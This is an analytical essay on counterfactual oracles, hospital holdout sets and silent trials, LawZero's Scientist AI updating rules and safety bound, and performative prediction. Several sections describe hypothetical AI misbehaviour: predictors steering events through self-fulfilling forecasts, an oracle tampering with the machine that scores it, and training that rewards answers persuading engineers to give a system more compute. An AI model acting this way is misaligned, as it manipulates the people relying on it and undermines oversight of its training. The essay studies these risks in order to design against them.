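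Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women at high risk. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, the best holdout set was 10,271 women out of about 400,000, or 2.6%. A second method of estimation gave 13,313 women and almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size evidently matters little near the optimum. The researchers advise erring on the high side, because expected cases can rise faster when the holdout set is too small. They didn't have the original patient data and estimated the score's improvement from synthetic data, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for hospitals.

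Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared holdout sets with the alternatives as the number of patients, N, grows. They measured excess harm, the harm beyond what would remain if doctors had a perfect score. With a well-chosen holdout set and increasingly frequent updates, excess harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so it only quadruples when the number of patients grows eightfold. If the developers never update the score, or refit it to patients whose doctors have seen it, excess harm grows at least in proportion to N.

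The proof assumes that risks change gradually and that more data keep making the model more accurate. If the chosen type of model can't represent the true risks, the loss grows in proportion to N even with a holdout set, although the researchers expect it to be lower than with the alternatives. They also assume that nobody recorded exactly how doctors responded to each score. With such records, statisticians might be able to work out the untreated risk without withholding any scores.

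### Silent trials

Hospitals already withhold predictions in another way, through silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about current patients that their clinicians can't see. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that reads kidney ultrasound images and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. In earlier testing, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen blocked kidney above an unblocked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50.

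The infants in the trial were younger than those in the original data, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. But the most important difference was that the images had been prepared in a different file format. Correcting this raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on the original cases and those from the silent trial, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The unread answers had revealed a serious failure before it could harm anyone, and most of the repair didn't depend on new training data.

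Other hospitals have run similar trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one covering 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The researchers stored each prediction of how long a child would stay, hid it from clinicians and later compared it with the actual stay. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, with widely varying methods and no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) raises concern about this lack of guidelines.

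Hospitals can hide predictions and score them later as part of their ordinary work, as they do in silent trials. But these trials usually withhold every prediction for a limited period before release, when no doctor yet depends on the model. A counterfactual oracle has to keep withholding some answers after customers rely on it. Holdout sets also withhold some predictions after release, but they are not yet standard practice, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024).

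### Answers that nobody can withhold

Chislett and colleagues compare two medical models to show when withholding predictions is defensible. SPARRA predicts a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors can look at the score, but it is only a small part of what they consider, and a patient without one is unlikely to suffer immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding a warning could lead to death, and Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

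Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' formula gives the same result. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, k₁ is infinite and no holdout set is justified. The service must then keep using an older model or find clean data elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for an AI guardrail, since an operator can't let an agent's dangerous action go ahead to find out whether the hidden warning was right.

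The sepsis model would get its labels within hours, but it can't withhold its answers. Withholding is possible with SPARRA, but the labels take a year to arrive. Many commercial predictions have neither problem. Chislett and colleagues mention a social media platform that predicts whether someone will click an advertisement, where the outcome arrives quickly and a missing prediction harms nobody.

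There are gentler ways to choose which patients go without a score. A health service could withhold it from whole hospitals or districts at random, so that everyone treated in the same place gets the same care. It could also ask for volunteers, but they would probably differ from other patients, so a model trained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. For commercial oracles, a commenter on *Contest* proposed "erasure insurance", which would compensate clients whose answers were withheld at random. This works when money can make up for the loss, as it might for a trader but not for a patient with sepsis.

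### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

Heitzig's complaint about forecasts that assume nobody will read them applies to every answer customers receive. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that a counterfactual oracle's answer may concern "another world, that we don't inhabit".

The size of this problem depends on how strongly readers affect the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so the read and unread answers are the same. When people want a forecast in order to prevent something, the unread answer is usually the better one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient with a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with it. A score that accounted for its own effect might settle at 30%. Doctors would respond with moderate treatment, which would bring the risk to 30% and make the score look accurate. A doctor who saw the untreated risk of 50% would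 treat more aggressively.

The complaint is strongest where customers need to know what will happen after everyone has reacted to the prediction, as with company profits or traffic. A counterfactual oracle predicts only what would happen if nobody read its answer. The Scientist AI proposal approaches such cases with questions that begin "if you were to output q", so that users can ask about the effects of an answer without rewarding the predictor for them.

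Withholding a forecast can also change how people behave. If the newspaper has published a figure for a bank every day for years and one morning prints nothing, depositors may suspect that the bank is failing. The oracle would then learn to predict how people behave when its forecast disappears, which is not how they would behave if there had never been a forecast. Making gaps frequent and publicly random would reduce this effect, but that means withholding more answers. The problem is smaller in medicine, because patients treated without a score get the same care that patients received before the score existed.

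### Leaks from other answers

An answer is unread only if the same information doesn't reach people by another route. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that after an erasure event, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that this will happen and answer for a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think users would be strongly tempted to do this and would ask again in different words, because they want answers to all their questions. A single provider can limit this by recognising repeated questions and applying one draw to all of them, which is why the earlier calculation counted different questions and not customers.

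The problem is harder when there are several providers. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its answer, but people can still read the other oracle's.

Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company, among the 26, that earns 10 when no forecast is public. Each withholds a few answers, but at different times, and readers rely on whichever forecast they can see. The first oracle predicts 10. When the second oracle's answer is unread, readers still see the first's forecast of 10 and the company earns 13, so the second learns to predict 13. The first then learns from cases where readers see 13, and moves to 14.8. The forecasts keep rising until both reach 17.5, even though neither developer has trained on its own published answers. This is the self-confirming forecast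 that erasure events were supposed to keep out of training.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that the oracles could avoid this by coordinating their random draws, so that all answers to a question are withheld together. Competing companies would have to agree on what counts as the same question and withhold their answers at the same moment. Human analysts who publish forecasts can have a similar influence and would be even harder to include. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only an oracle trained to predict a world without oracles would be fully protected, and that nobody knows how to train one.

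Leaks do more damage when readers react more strongly to forecasts. If a forecast moved profits by 5% of its value instead of 60%, the two oracles would still influence each other, but their forecasts would settle much closer to the profit that would occur if nobody read them. Leaks matter most for a few widely followed forecasts of markets, elections and bank runs, where influence is also most dangerous.

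A similar problem arises in medicine, where doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn to guess the scores of the holdout patients and treat them accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some doctors could treat only holdout patients and others only patients with scores, but a newspaper can't separate its readers this way.

### Influence on later questions

The reward formula scores one question at a time, but training might produce a model that also optimizes for its scores on later questions. Such a model could use published answers, which earn no reward themselves, to make future questions easier. For example, a published forecast could drive a shaky bank out of business, which would remove a hard question about that bank from next month's list.

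Wei Dai treats this as an unsolved problem of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. Commenters on the post disagreed about how likely the problem was. One imagined a learning procedure that scrambles a model's weights after every failure and leaves them unchanged after every success. If this procedure runs long enough, it will tend to keep a model that succeeds in all later episodes, by whatever means. The commenter later accepted that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to do better on the current episode, but thought it might apply to evolutionary methods. Another commenter replied that gradient descent could still produce far-sighted models if they were simpler or easier to find.

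The first argument fits the results of Krueger and colleagues, whose learners manipulated at high rates only after the researchers added selection between them. It also means that choosing between models by their unread scores can be unsafe. Suppose the newspaper runs a different version of its oracle in each of ten countries for a year and keeps the one with the best unread scores. A version whose published forecasts made its country's banks more predictable would have an advantage. The newspaper could avoid this by testing only candidates that have never published anything and giving them all the same unread questions.

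Rubi and Johannes think an oracle probably has to focus on one question at a time to be safe. They find it plausible that many training methods produce this by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely. They also point out that an oracle asked to predict a world where nobody reads its answer may still choose that answer for its effects in the real world. Similarly, a person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter is answering about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress real friends.

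The random draw prevents readers' reactions from affecting the reward, but it doesn't protect the automatic scorer that calculates the reward. The scorer is a physical machine, and a commenter on Dai's post objected that a capable oracle might find ways to interfere with it. Training can't easily rule this out, because a model that aims for accurate answers and one that aims for a high recorded score behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper. Dai originally argued that a simple, isolated scorer would remove the danger, but later added a note withdrawing that argument.

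### Erasure events inside a model

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a counterfactual oracle that never withholds a real answer. It uses two descriptions of the world. In the learning world, the oracle displays its answers on a screen, and a machine learning system records what happens and uses those records to model how the world works. The planning world uses the same model, except that people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays it in the real one.

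This would remove most of the drawbacks discussed so far. Every customer would get an answer, and even a sepsis warning could always appear. The oracle can keep its model of the world up to date from everything it observes, including how people react to its answers. The protection now comes from how the oracle chooses an answer rather than from keeping those reactions out of the training data. In the planning world, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the outcome.

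In exchange, the learned model has to be accurate about a situation it never observes. Holtman points out that the screen is always blank in the planning world but never blank in the records. In the company example, the model's data would include only profits that forecasts had already influenced, and it would have to infer what the companies would have earned without them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general without further information, because different untreated risks can be consistent with the same treated results. When the forecasts stay the same, a company that earns 13 after a forecast of 10 might have earned 10 without the forecast, or might have earned 13 anyway because readers ignored it.

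Holtman suggests training on earlier occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If a newspaper published a forecast about house prices and nothing about a particular bank, its readers learned no more about that bank's prospects than they would have from a blank screen. Such records could be plentiful, but they are not a random sample. Newspapers tend to ask about banks that are already in the news, so the banks without forecasts will mostly be those that attract little attention. A model trained on these records may therefore underestimate the risk at a troubled bank.

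Real erasure events provide the missing observations. Holtman describes them as a special kind of exploration, in which a system tries something it wouldn't otherwise do to learn what happens. A developer could combine the two designs, using the planning world for most of the learning and withholding a small number of real answers to check its predictions. This would probably require fewer unread answers than training on them alone. For a sepsis alarm, where withholding even one answer is unacceptable, the developer would have no way to check the model's predictions about what happens when answers go unread.

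## How the Scientist AI proposal takes in new data

A counterfactual oracle learns continuously, but some of its answers must be withheld for it to do so. Scientist AI instead keeps its weights fixed while a version is in use, and learns about later events when its developers train a new version on a larger set of records. Bengio and colleagues set out rules for this that do much more than ban learning during use.

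### A target fixed by the data

The part of the system that makes forecasts is called the Predictor. It takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true given x. LawZero gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. Training moves these outputs towards a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Dₙ is a dataset of n records that doesn't change during training. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities that apply before any records come in. It covers a vast range of causal models, programs that describe how each fact depends on others, and it favours short ones. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the models that explain the records well. Once the designers have chosen a prior and a dataset, every question has a single target answer. Nobody can compute that answer exactly, and the Predictor only approximates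 it.

Before training, software converts raw text into records, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems enter as facts. Almost everything else enters in the form "source S said X", with a date. If a bank's chief executive tells reporters that deposits are stable, the dataset records that she said so. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training has to include its truth among the possible explanations of why she made it.

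This helps with updating because fresh data consist largely of unchecked news reports and rumours. "A blogger wrote on Tuesday that the bank was insolvent" stays true even if the bank turns out to be sound. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly argue that if the internet were flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would mostly learn about the people making them. However, Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

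### What may change the weights

Requirement 3.36 is the central rule of consequence-invariant training. Under it, the training objective, the weight-update procedure and the rule for choosing between checkpoints (versions saved during training) may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. If the newspaper publishes a forecast on Monday and the bank fails on Friday, the failure can't change the weights in the current run. Only scores computed from Dₙ may decide between checkpoints.

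The requirement also covers consequences that have not happened yet. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warns about a system that never interacts with the world during training but models how biased answers would affect the world. If the system's objective counted expected future errors, training could favour answers that influence engineers to give it more computing power, because the extra power would reduce those errors.

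Developers may add Friday's result to a larger dataset that still contains all of Dₙ, and train another Predictor on that dataset. It would record both the bank's failure and the newspaper's earlier forecast of a 90% chance of a run, and the new Predictor can learn from the two as it would from a human analyst's forecast and what followed. Training rewards the new Predictor for explaining the failure, not for having caused it. Whether a series of such training runs can still form a loop is a separate question.

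The rule may have a gap. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues also rule out using outcomes after release to select future Predictors, but Requirement 3.36 formally covers only a single training process. A developer who chose the network design for next year's run because it had produced this year's best live forecasts would break the broader statement, but perhaps not the requirement as written. Any operator will want to know how well its forecasts are doing, so this is a likely way for the restriction to weaken without anyone deciding to drop it.

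Following the rules strictly would also make each update take a lot of compute, because Bengio and colleagues' safety argument starts from a randomly initialised network, not an existing language model. Continuing from last year's weights would probably take less, but the developers would then be starting from a trained system and would have to make the safety argument again for that case.

### Asking about an answer before giving it

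A Predictor that never learns from live scores still has to forecast what will happen once people read its forecast. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of an answer as an intervention, an action that sets one variable from outside. The probability of a bank run if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 60% is then written as Q(y | x, do(answer = 60%)), where Q is the Predictor's output. An intervention can change estimates about the future but not about the past. A 90% figure stipulated by the questioner is therefore not evidence that the bank was already in trouble, as a 90% forecast from a well-informed source normally would be.

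Fornasiere and colleagues describe training on questions of this kind, which ask for the probability of an event "if you were to output q". Training covers many values of q, and the Predictor never decides which one people will see. That decision belongs to the Scaffold, ordinary software that surrounds the Predictor. The Scaffold looks for a value that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

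For the bank whose depositors react according to the formula by Oesterheld and colleagues, the Scientist AI would find three solutions: 10%, 60% and 90%. It must then choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the least predicted harm, which here is presumably 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits least about the future, which would be 60%. Both rules are reasonable, but because each forecast comes true once published, a run is six times as likely under the second as under the first. Heitzig would avoid the choice by returning a set of answers. The design moves the choice from the learned weights into code that people can read, though the forecast chosen still influences events.

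The Scaffold also runs a safety check before releasing an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if the difference is too large. This assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be false for a newspaper whose readers notice a missing forecast.

All of this depends on the Predictor knowing how readers respond. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating "if you were to output q" questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset. Nobody has yet shown how well lessons from toy situations would carry over to something like a bank run.

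A further device keeps forecasts about the future from distorting beliefs about the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

J is the total error that training tries to reduce. J_past measures how poorly the Predictor explains its records, such as why earlier rumours led to runs. J_future measures how far its forecasts depart from what those explanations imply. The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes the explanations to J_future as fixed numbers, so training can correct a forecast to fit an explanation but not the reverse. Without sg, training might push the Predictor towards a theory of how depositors panic because that theory makes future events easier to predict, even though another theory fits the records better.

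Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this split satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance. In practice, if one network produces both the forecasts and the explanations, changing its weights to improve the forecasts will also change the explanations, unless the developers keep the relevant weights separate.

### A marker that follows the forecast

The paper's example of a random walk illustrates the formal definition. A marker on a number line moves one place left or right at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of a move to the right, the marker moves right with a probability of 70%. This probability can't go below 25% or above 75%, and every forecast within those limits is exactly correct.

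A Predictor could use this to move the marker to +10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below +10, and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The marker would drift to +10 and stay near it, and every forecast would be perfectly calibrated. Steering would also improve the Predictor's accuracy score, because forecasts of 75% or 25% would have an average squared error of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a Predictor that always forecast 50%.

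Consequence invariance rules this strategy out. Random coin flips will decide the moves, and nothing in the past distinguishes a given future from its mirror image, in which left and right are swapped. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving right at +5, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving left at −5. Steering to +10 requires forecasting that a move right is more likely at both points, which violates this symmetry.

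The protection is incomplete, and Bengio and colleagues point out some of the gaps. The Predictor can still steer the marker to zero, because pushing it inwards from both sides is symmetrical. It can also push the marker towards +10 from the right of zero, provided that it pushes equally hard towards −10 from the left. The result also depends on a prior that treats all forecasts as equally likely. The protection is stronger in situations with more symmetries, but the paper does not analyse this effect.

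Real forecasting problems probably have few such symmetric outcomes. A bank's failure and its survival are rarely equally likely, and they leave the rest of the economy in very different states. The symmetry may therefore be of little use in judging whether a Predictor can favour one over the other. For the newspaper, most of the protection would have to come from Requirement 3.36, which removes the signal that could teach a Predictor to steer.

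### New facts in the question

An operator can use this morning's news without waiting for the next training run by putting it in the context x. The context and the dataset have almost the same role in Bayes' rule, since the probability of y is conditioned on both. With an exact posterior, new context would change the probabilities of theories about how banks work as well as those of claims about a particular bank.

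Suppose the dataset is consistent with two theories. In the older one, a serious rumour leads to a bank run 2% of the time. In the newer one, depositors move their money by phone, and a rumour leads to a run 20% of the time. If the newer theory has a probability of 10%, the forecast after a rumour is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The operator then adds 20 recent rumours to the context, four of which led to runs. These cases are about 390 times as likely under the newer theory, so its probability rises to nearly 98% and the forecast to 19.6%. The posterior has adjusted to concept drift without any change to the weights.

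A trained network may do much worse than this. It only approximates the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues limit the length of its queries, so a year of world events won't fit into one question. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so the operator has to supply the 20 cases again each time. These practical limits are the main reason a system built on this design would still need new training runs.

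Bengio and colleagues don't rely heavily on context to keep the Scientist AI current. They discuss it mainly in an appendix, in reply to the objection that competitive AI systems must be able to search for information and use tools. They let the Scaffold fetch documents only if the documents go through contextualization, the search serves to reduce error on the current question, and the results enter only as information on which the answer depends. They leave the design of a tool-using system to later work.

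The same appendix raises the objection that data are "finite, shifting, and sometimes adversarially curated". The reply addresses limited data and computing power but barely addresses shifting data. It recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large, which helps only if the Predictor detects that something has changed.

### Fixed laws, changing conditions

Adding context and retraining both work only if the past is a guide to the future. The design assumes this in Requirement 3.32, which says that every future variable must have a past variable governed by an identical causal mechanism. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the assumption that causal laws don't change over time. With more data, the Predictor can change its estimate of which laws are true, but it can't conclude that the laws changed last year. Under this assumption, most drift is a change in conditions while the laws stay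 the same.

This is very plausible in physics. A spacecraft launched next year will obey the same laws as one launched in 1970, and a new engine only changes the numbers that go into the calculation. It can often be true in medicine too. EuroSCORE came to overestimate deaths after heart surgery, and if the reason was better care, a model that included quality of care as an input might have stayed accurate. The difficulty in such cases is recording the conditions that matter, which a dataset may omit because they had never varied before.

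The assumption is harder to defend for markets. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations measured under one economic policy can break down under another because people adapt to the policy. Similarly, once depositors have seen customers empty a bank by phone in an afternoon, each expects the others to withdraw quickly, and the next rumour may have a much greater effect than the last.

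A defender can reply that the underlying mechanism is the same, since people still want to protect their savings and still watch what others do, and only their expectations have changed. This reply is always available, because the mechanism can be described at ever lower levels, down to the physics of depositors' brains. But nobody can forecast a bank run from that physics, and a mechanism described at a level where forecasting is feasible may have changed.

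Institutions raise a similar problem. If a government creates a deposit-insurance scheme, the operator can put the text of the law in the context, but it is harder to infer how officials will apply it in their first real panic, because nobody has seen them do it. Requirement 3.32 doesn't guarantee relevant data here, because its past variables include anything that could have helped cause a record, whether or not anybody observed it.

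Knowing the stable law may not help much against adversaries. A guardrail can correctly predict that criminals will look for actions it approves without being able to work out which action they will find.

### What the safety bound covers

The main theorem concerns a Predictor that ends up with harmful aims of its own, even though nothing in training rewards them. The designers specify a harmful event H. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, raises the odds of H by more than an allowed amount compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

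probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share of a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

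The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the result's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

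The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. A single mistake in a Predictor's model of what harms vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 errors. The paper concedes that its sparsity estimate can break down if harmful errors hardly affect the training error. Developers can't calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. They could disprove a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate was right.

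The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If no signal points towards harmful outcomes, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example because they share some feature with accurate ones. This argument is reasonable but not a proof. Even without it, a weaker result holds, in which the Predictor approaches Pₙ given unlimited computing power and becomes as safe as Pₙ would be behind the same guardrail.

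Bengio and colleagues also assume that training approaches Pₙ on the questions people ask, and that statements about unobserved facts keep their ordinary meaning inside the system. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the danger that these meanings drift, and said he couldn't completely rule it out. The designers must also check that many answers, each acceptable alone, don't add up to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do prove that, given their definitions, Pₙ itself is consequence-invariant.

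For an ageing predictor, the theorem's most important limit is that it measures harm by the estimates of Pₙ, not by what happens in the world. In the case of the criminals who empty accounts through a new payment service, Pₙ rates the connection as harmless if nothing in the dataset points to the attack. A Predictor that agrees with Pₙ then counts as safe even though it approves the theft. The theorem addresses hidden aims, but a guardrail without hidden aims can still fail because it is out of date. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't settle whether the data are sufficient to recognise a hazard.

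The bound also covers only one Predictor from one training run, not several Predictors that influence one another or agents built on top of one. A developer who trains ten successive versions, each with a one-in-a-million bound, can add these to get a combined bound of one in 100,000. But each run must meet the conditions separately, including a neutrally built prior and dataset. Bengio and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a dataset would accidentally steer the posterior towards some outcome, and their analysis excludes deliberate attempts. Their judgement about accidental steering is easier to accept for a first dataset than for a later one full of events that earlier Predictors influenced.

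### What LawZero has built

There is little public evidence of a working Predictor. LawZero's *Research* page, as of November 2026, listed three papers, none of which reported training one. Only one included experiments, which tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect artificial disturbances to their internal activations. The list omits the paper with the safety theorem, so other unlisted or unpublished work may exist. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the project as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

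LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026 that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) present Scientist AI as a set of design requirements to be combined with other controls, such as independent verification and monitoring. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail tool for existing models.

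Nobody has published measurements of how quickly a Scientist AI Predictor goes out of date, how far context can compensate, or what a new training run costs. The updating rules are precise enough for a developer to follow, but their effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Learning causes without experiments

A passive predictor may lack more than fresh data. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't work out what causes what from observation alone. If rumours and bank runs occur together, the rumours may cause the runs, early withdrawals may start the rumours, or hidden losses may cause both. A system can't tell which explanation is right from any amount of such data unless it also takes actions or makes causal assumptions. If this is right, developers would be under pressure to let their systems act even if the data never went out of date.

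A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author answered that such a system would only index human knowledge, and that the order of events doesn't solve much.

A better reply is that a system can learn from experiments without performing them. When researchers assign a drug to patients at random, anyone who reads the results can learn the drug's effect, even if they took no part in the trial. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. In his talk, Bengio compared the system to a theoretical scientist, who tries to explain experimental data but doesn't plan the experiments. The objection is right that the data must contain interventions, but it doesn't follow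 that the Predictor has to make them.

That still leaves questions on which nobody has run the right experiment. Suppose one theory implies that calming a rumour would cut the risk of a run from 20% to 5%, while another implies that it would make no difference. If past data support both equally, the Predictor will put the risk after calming the rumour at 12.5%. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system averages across the theories and has no drive to find out which is true. The answer reflects the evidence, but a central bank deciding whether to spend money on calming rumours would much rather know which theory is right.

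People can then run the experiment, or the Scaffold can do so under explicit rules, and the result can become context for the Predictor or a record in its next dataset. This is slower than letting a model learn by trial and error, and the objection is probably right that it would put the developer at some disadvantage. But that disadvantage pushes the developer to run more experiments, which doesn't require training the Predictor on the outcomes of its own published answers.

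The objection is hardest to answer when the causal question is how people react to the Predictor's own answers. No one can run an experiment on this before the first release, and records of human forecasters are an imperfect substitute because readers may trust a machine more or less than an analyst. After the release, the newspaper will tend to publish high forecasts for banks that are already weak, which makes it hard to separate the forecast's effect from the bank's weakness. Randomly withholding some answers, as a counterfactual oracle does, would help to separate the two. The results could enter the next dataset as ordinary records, so this would fit the rules for updating.

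## When repeated offline retraining becomes a feedback loop

Bengio and colleagues' rules for Scientist AI allow developers to train each new version on records of what happened after the last version's forecasts. Every training run is offline, because its dataset is complete before the run starts. But each version influences the events its successor learns from, so a long series of offline runs might amount to slow online training. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction in general as such a cycle, in which developers optimise a model and its release then shifts the data.

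Retraining on the outcomes of published forecasts could by itself make forecasts drift from version to version towards values that come true only because people read them. Repeated retraining could also reward steering if versions whose forecasts make events easier to predict tend to replace the others, but this requires some way to compare the effects of different forecasts.

### Where retraining settles

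Repeated retraining can make forecasts drift, as Armstrong and O'Rorke's fictional company shows. The company earns 10 if no forecast is published, and otherwise earns 7 plus 60% of the published forecast. If a developer publishes a forecast of 10 and retrains on each resulting profit, the next three versions forecast 13, 14.8 and 15.88. Each retraining closes 40% of the remaining distance to 17.5, where the forecast and the profit agree.

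Repeated retraining means training a new version at intervals on data that include what happened while earlier versions were in use. *Performative Prediction* describes it with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with weights θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is that model's loss, or error, on a case Z, each retraining sets

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

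The new version is the one with the smallest average error on the data that its predecessor's release produced. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because releasing it brings about data that agree with it:

θ_S = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S).

A performative optimum is the model with the smallest average error on the data that its own release produces:

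θ_O = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In the formula for the optimum, changing θ changes the data as well as the loss, so finding the optimum means comparing the effects of different forecasts. Retraining does not compare these effects, because its data already exist when training starts.

According to the paper's main theorem, retraining settles on a single stable point from any starting point if

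ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the weights change by one unit. The loss has curvature at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if this factor is below one. This requires the data to react weakly to a change in the model, compared with how firmly they determine which model is best. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that raising the forecast by one moves the outcome by less than one. The company's profit moves by 0.6, so repeated retraining brings its forecasts to the stable point.

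If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so successive versions forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Large neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumption about curvature, so for them the condition is a guide to what matters, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle.

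*Performative Prediction* also analyses a procedure much closer to online training, in which the model takes one small gradient step on the data that its current version produces and is then redeployed immediately. Under a stricter limit on ε, this procedure reaches the same stable point. Many offline runs therefore amount to online training as far as drift is concerned. Whether a developer updates the company forecasts every hour or retrains once a year, the forecasts move toward 17.5, and freezing the weights between updates only slows the process.

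Training only matched each forecast to a profit that already existed, so no version gained anything by raising the profit. The drift is still costly for investors, who end up paying for a company that earns 17.5 only while people believe the forecast. An accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the final forecast is exactly right.

### When one outcome is easier to predict

For this company, the stable point is also the performative optimum, because a forecast of 17.5 has no error. The two can differ when some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Suppose a bank suffers a run 10% of the time when the newspaper's forecast is below 50%, and 98% of the time otherwise. If the newspaper starts by publishing 20%, one bank in ten suffers a run, so the next version forecasts 10%. That forecast is a stable point because further retraining doesn't change it.

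A forecast of 98% is also a stable point, and it scores much better than 10%. When a forecast p is exactly right, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.0196 at 98%. A learner that tried both forecasts and compared their scores would choose 98%, which would lead to 88 more runs for every 100 banks. Retraining from 20% never produces the data to show this, because it never publishes a forecast above 50%.

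This protection depends on the starting point. A version trained on records from a financial panic might begin at 60%, and retraining would then take it to 98% and keep it there. The starting point also matters under the smoother formula by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Retraining leaves a forecast of exactly 60% unchanged, but slowly moves one of 55% down to 10% and one of 65% up to 90%.

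The best-scoring forecast need not be accurate. In an example adapted from *Performative Prediction*, an event has a 70% chance of happening after a forecast of 50%, and every extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 75%. A forecast of 83% makes the true probability only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The higher forecast makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the average error by more than the inaccuracy adds to it.

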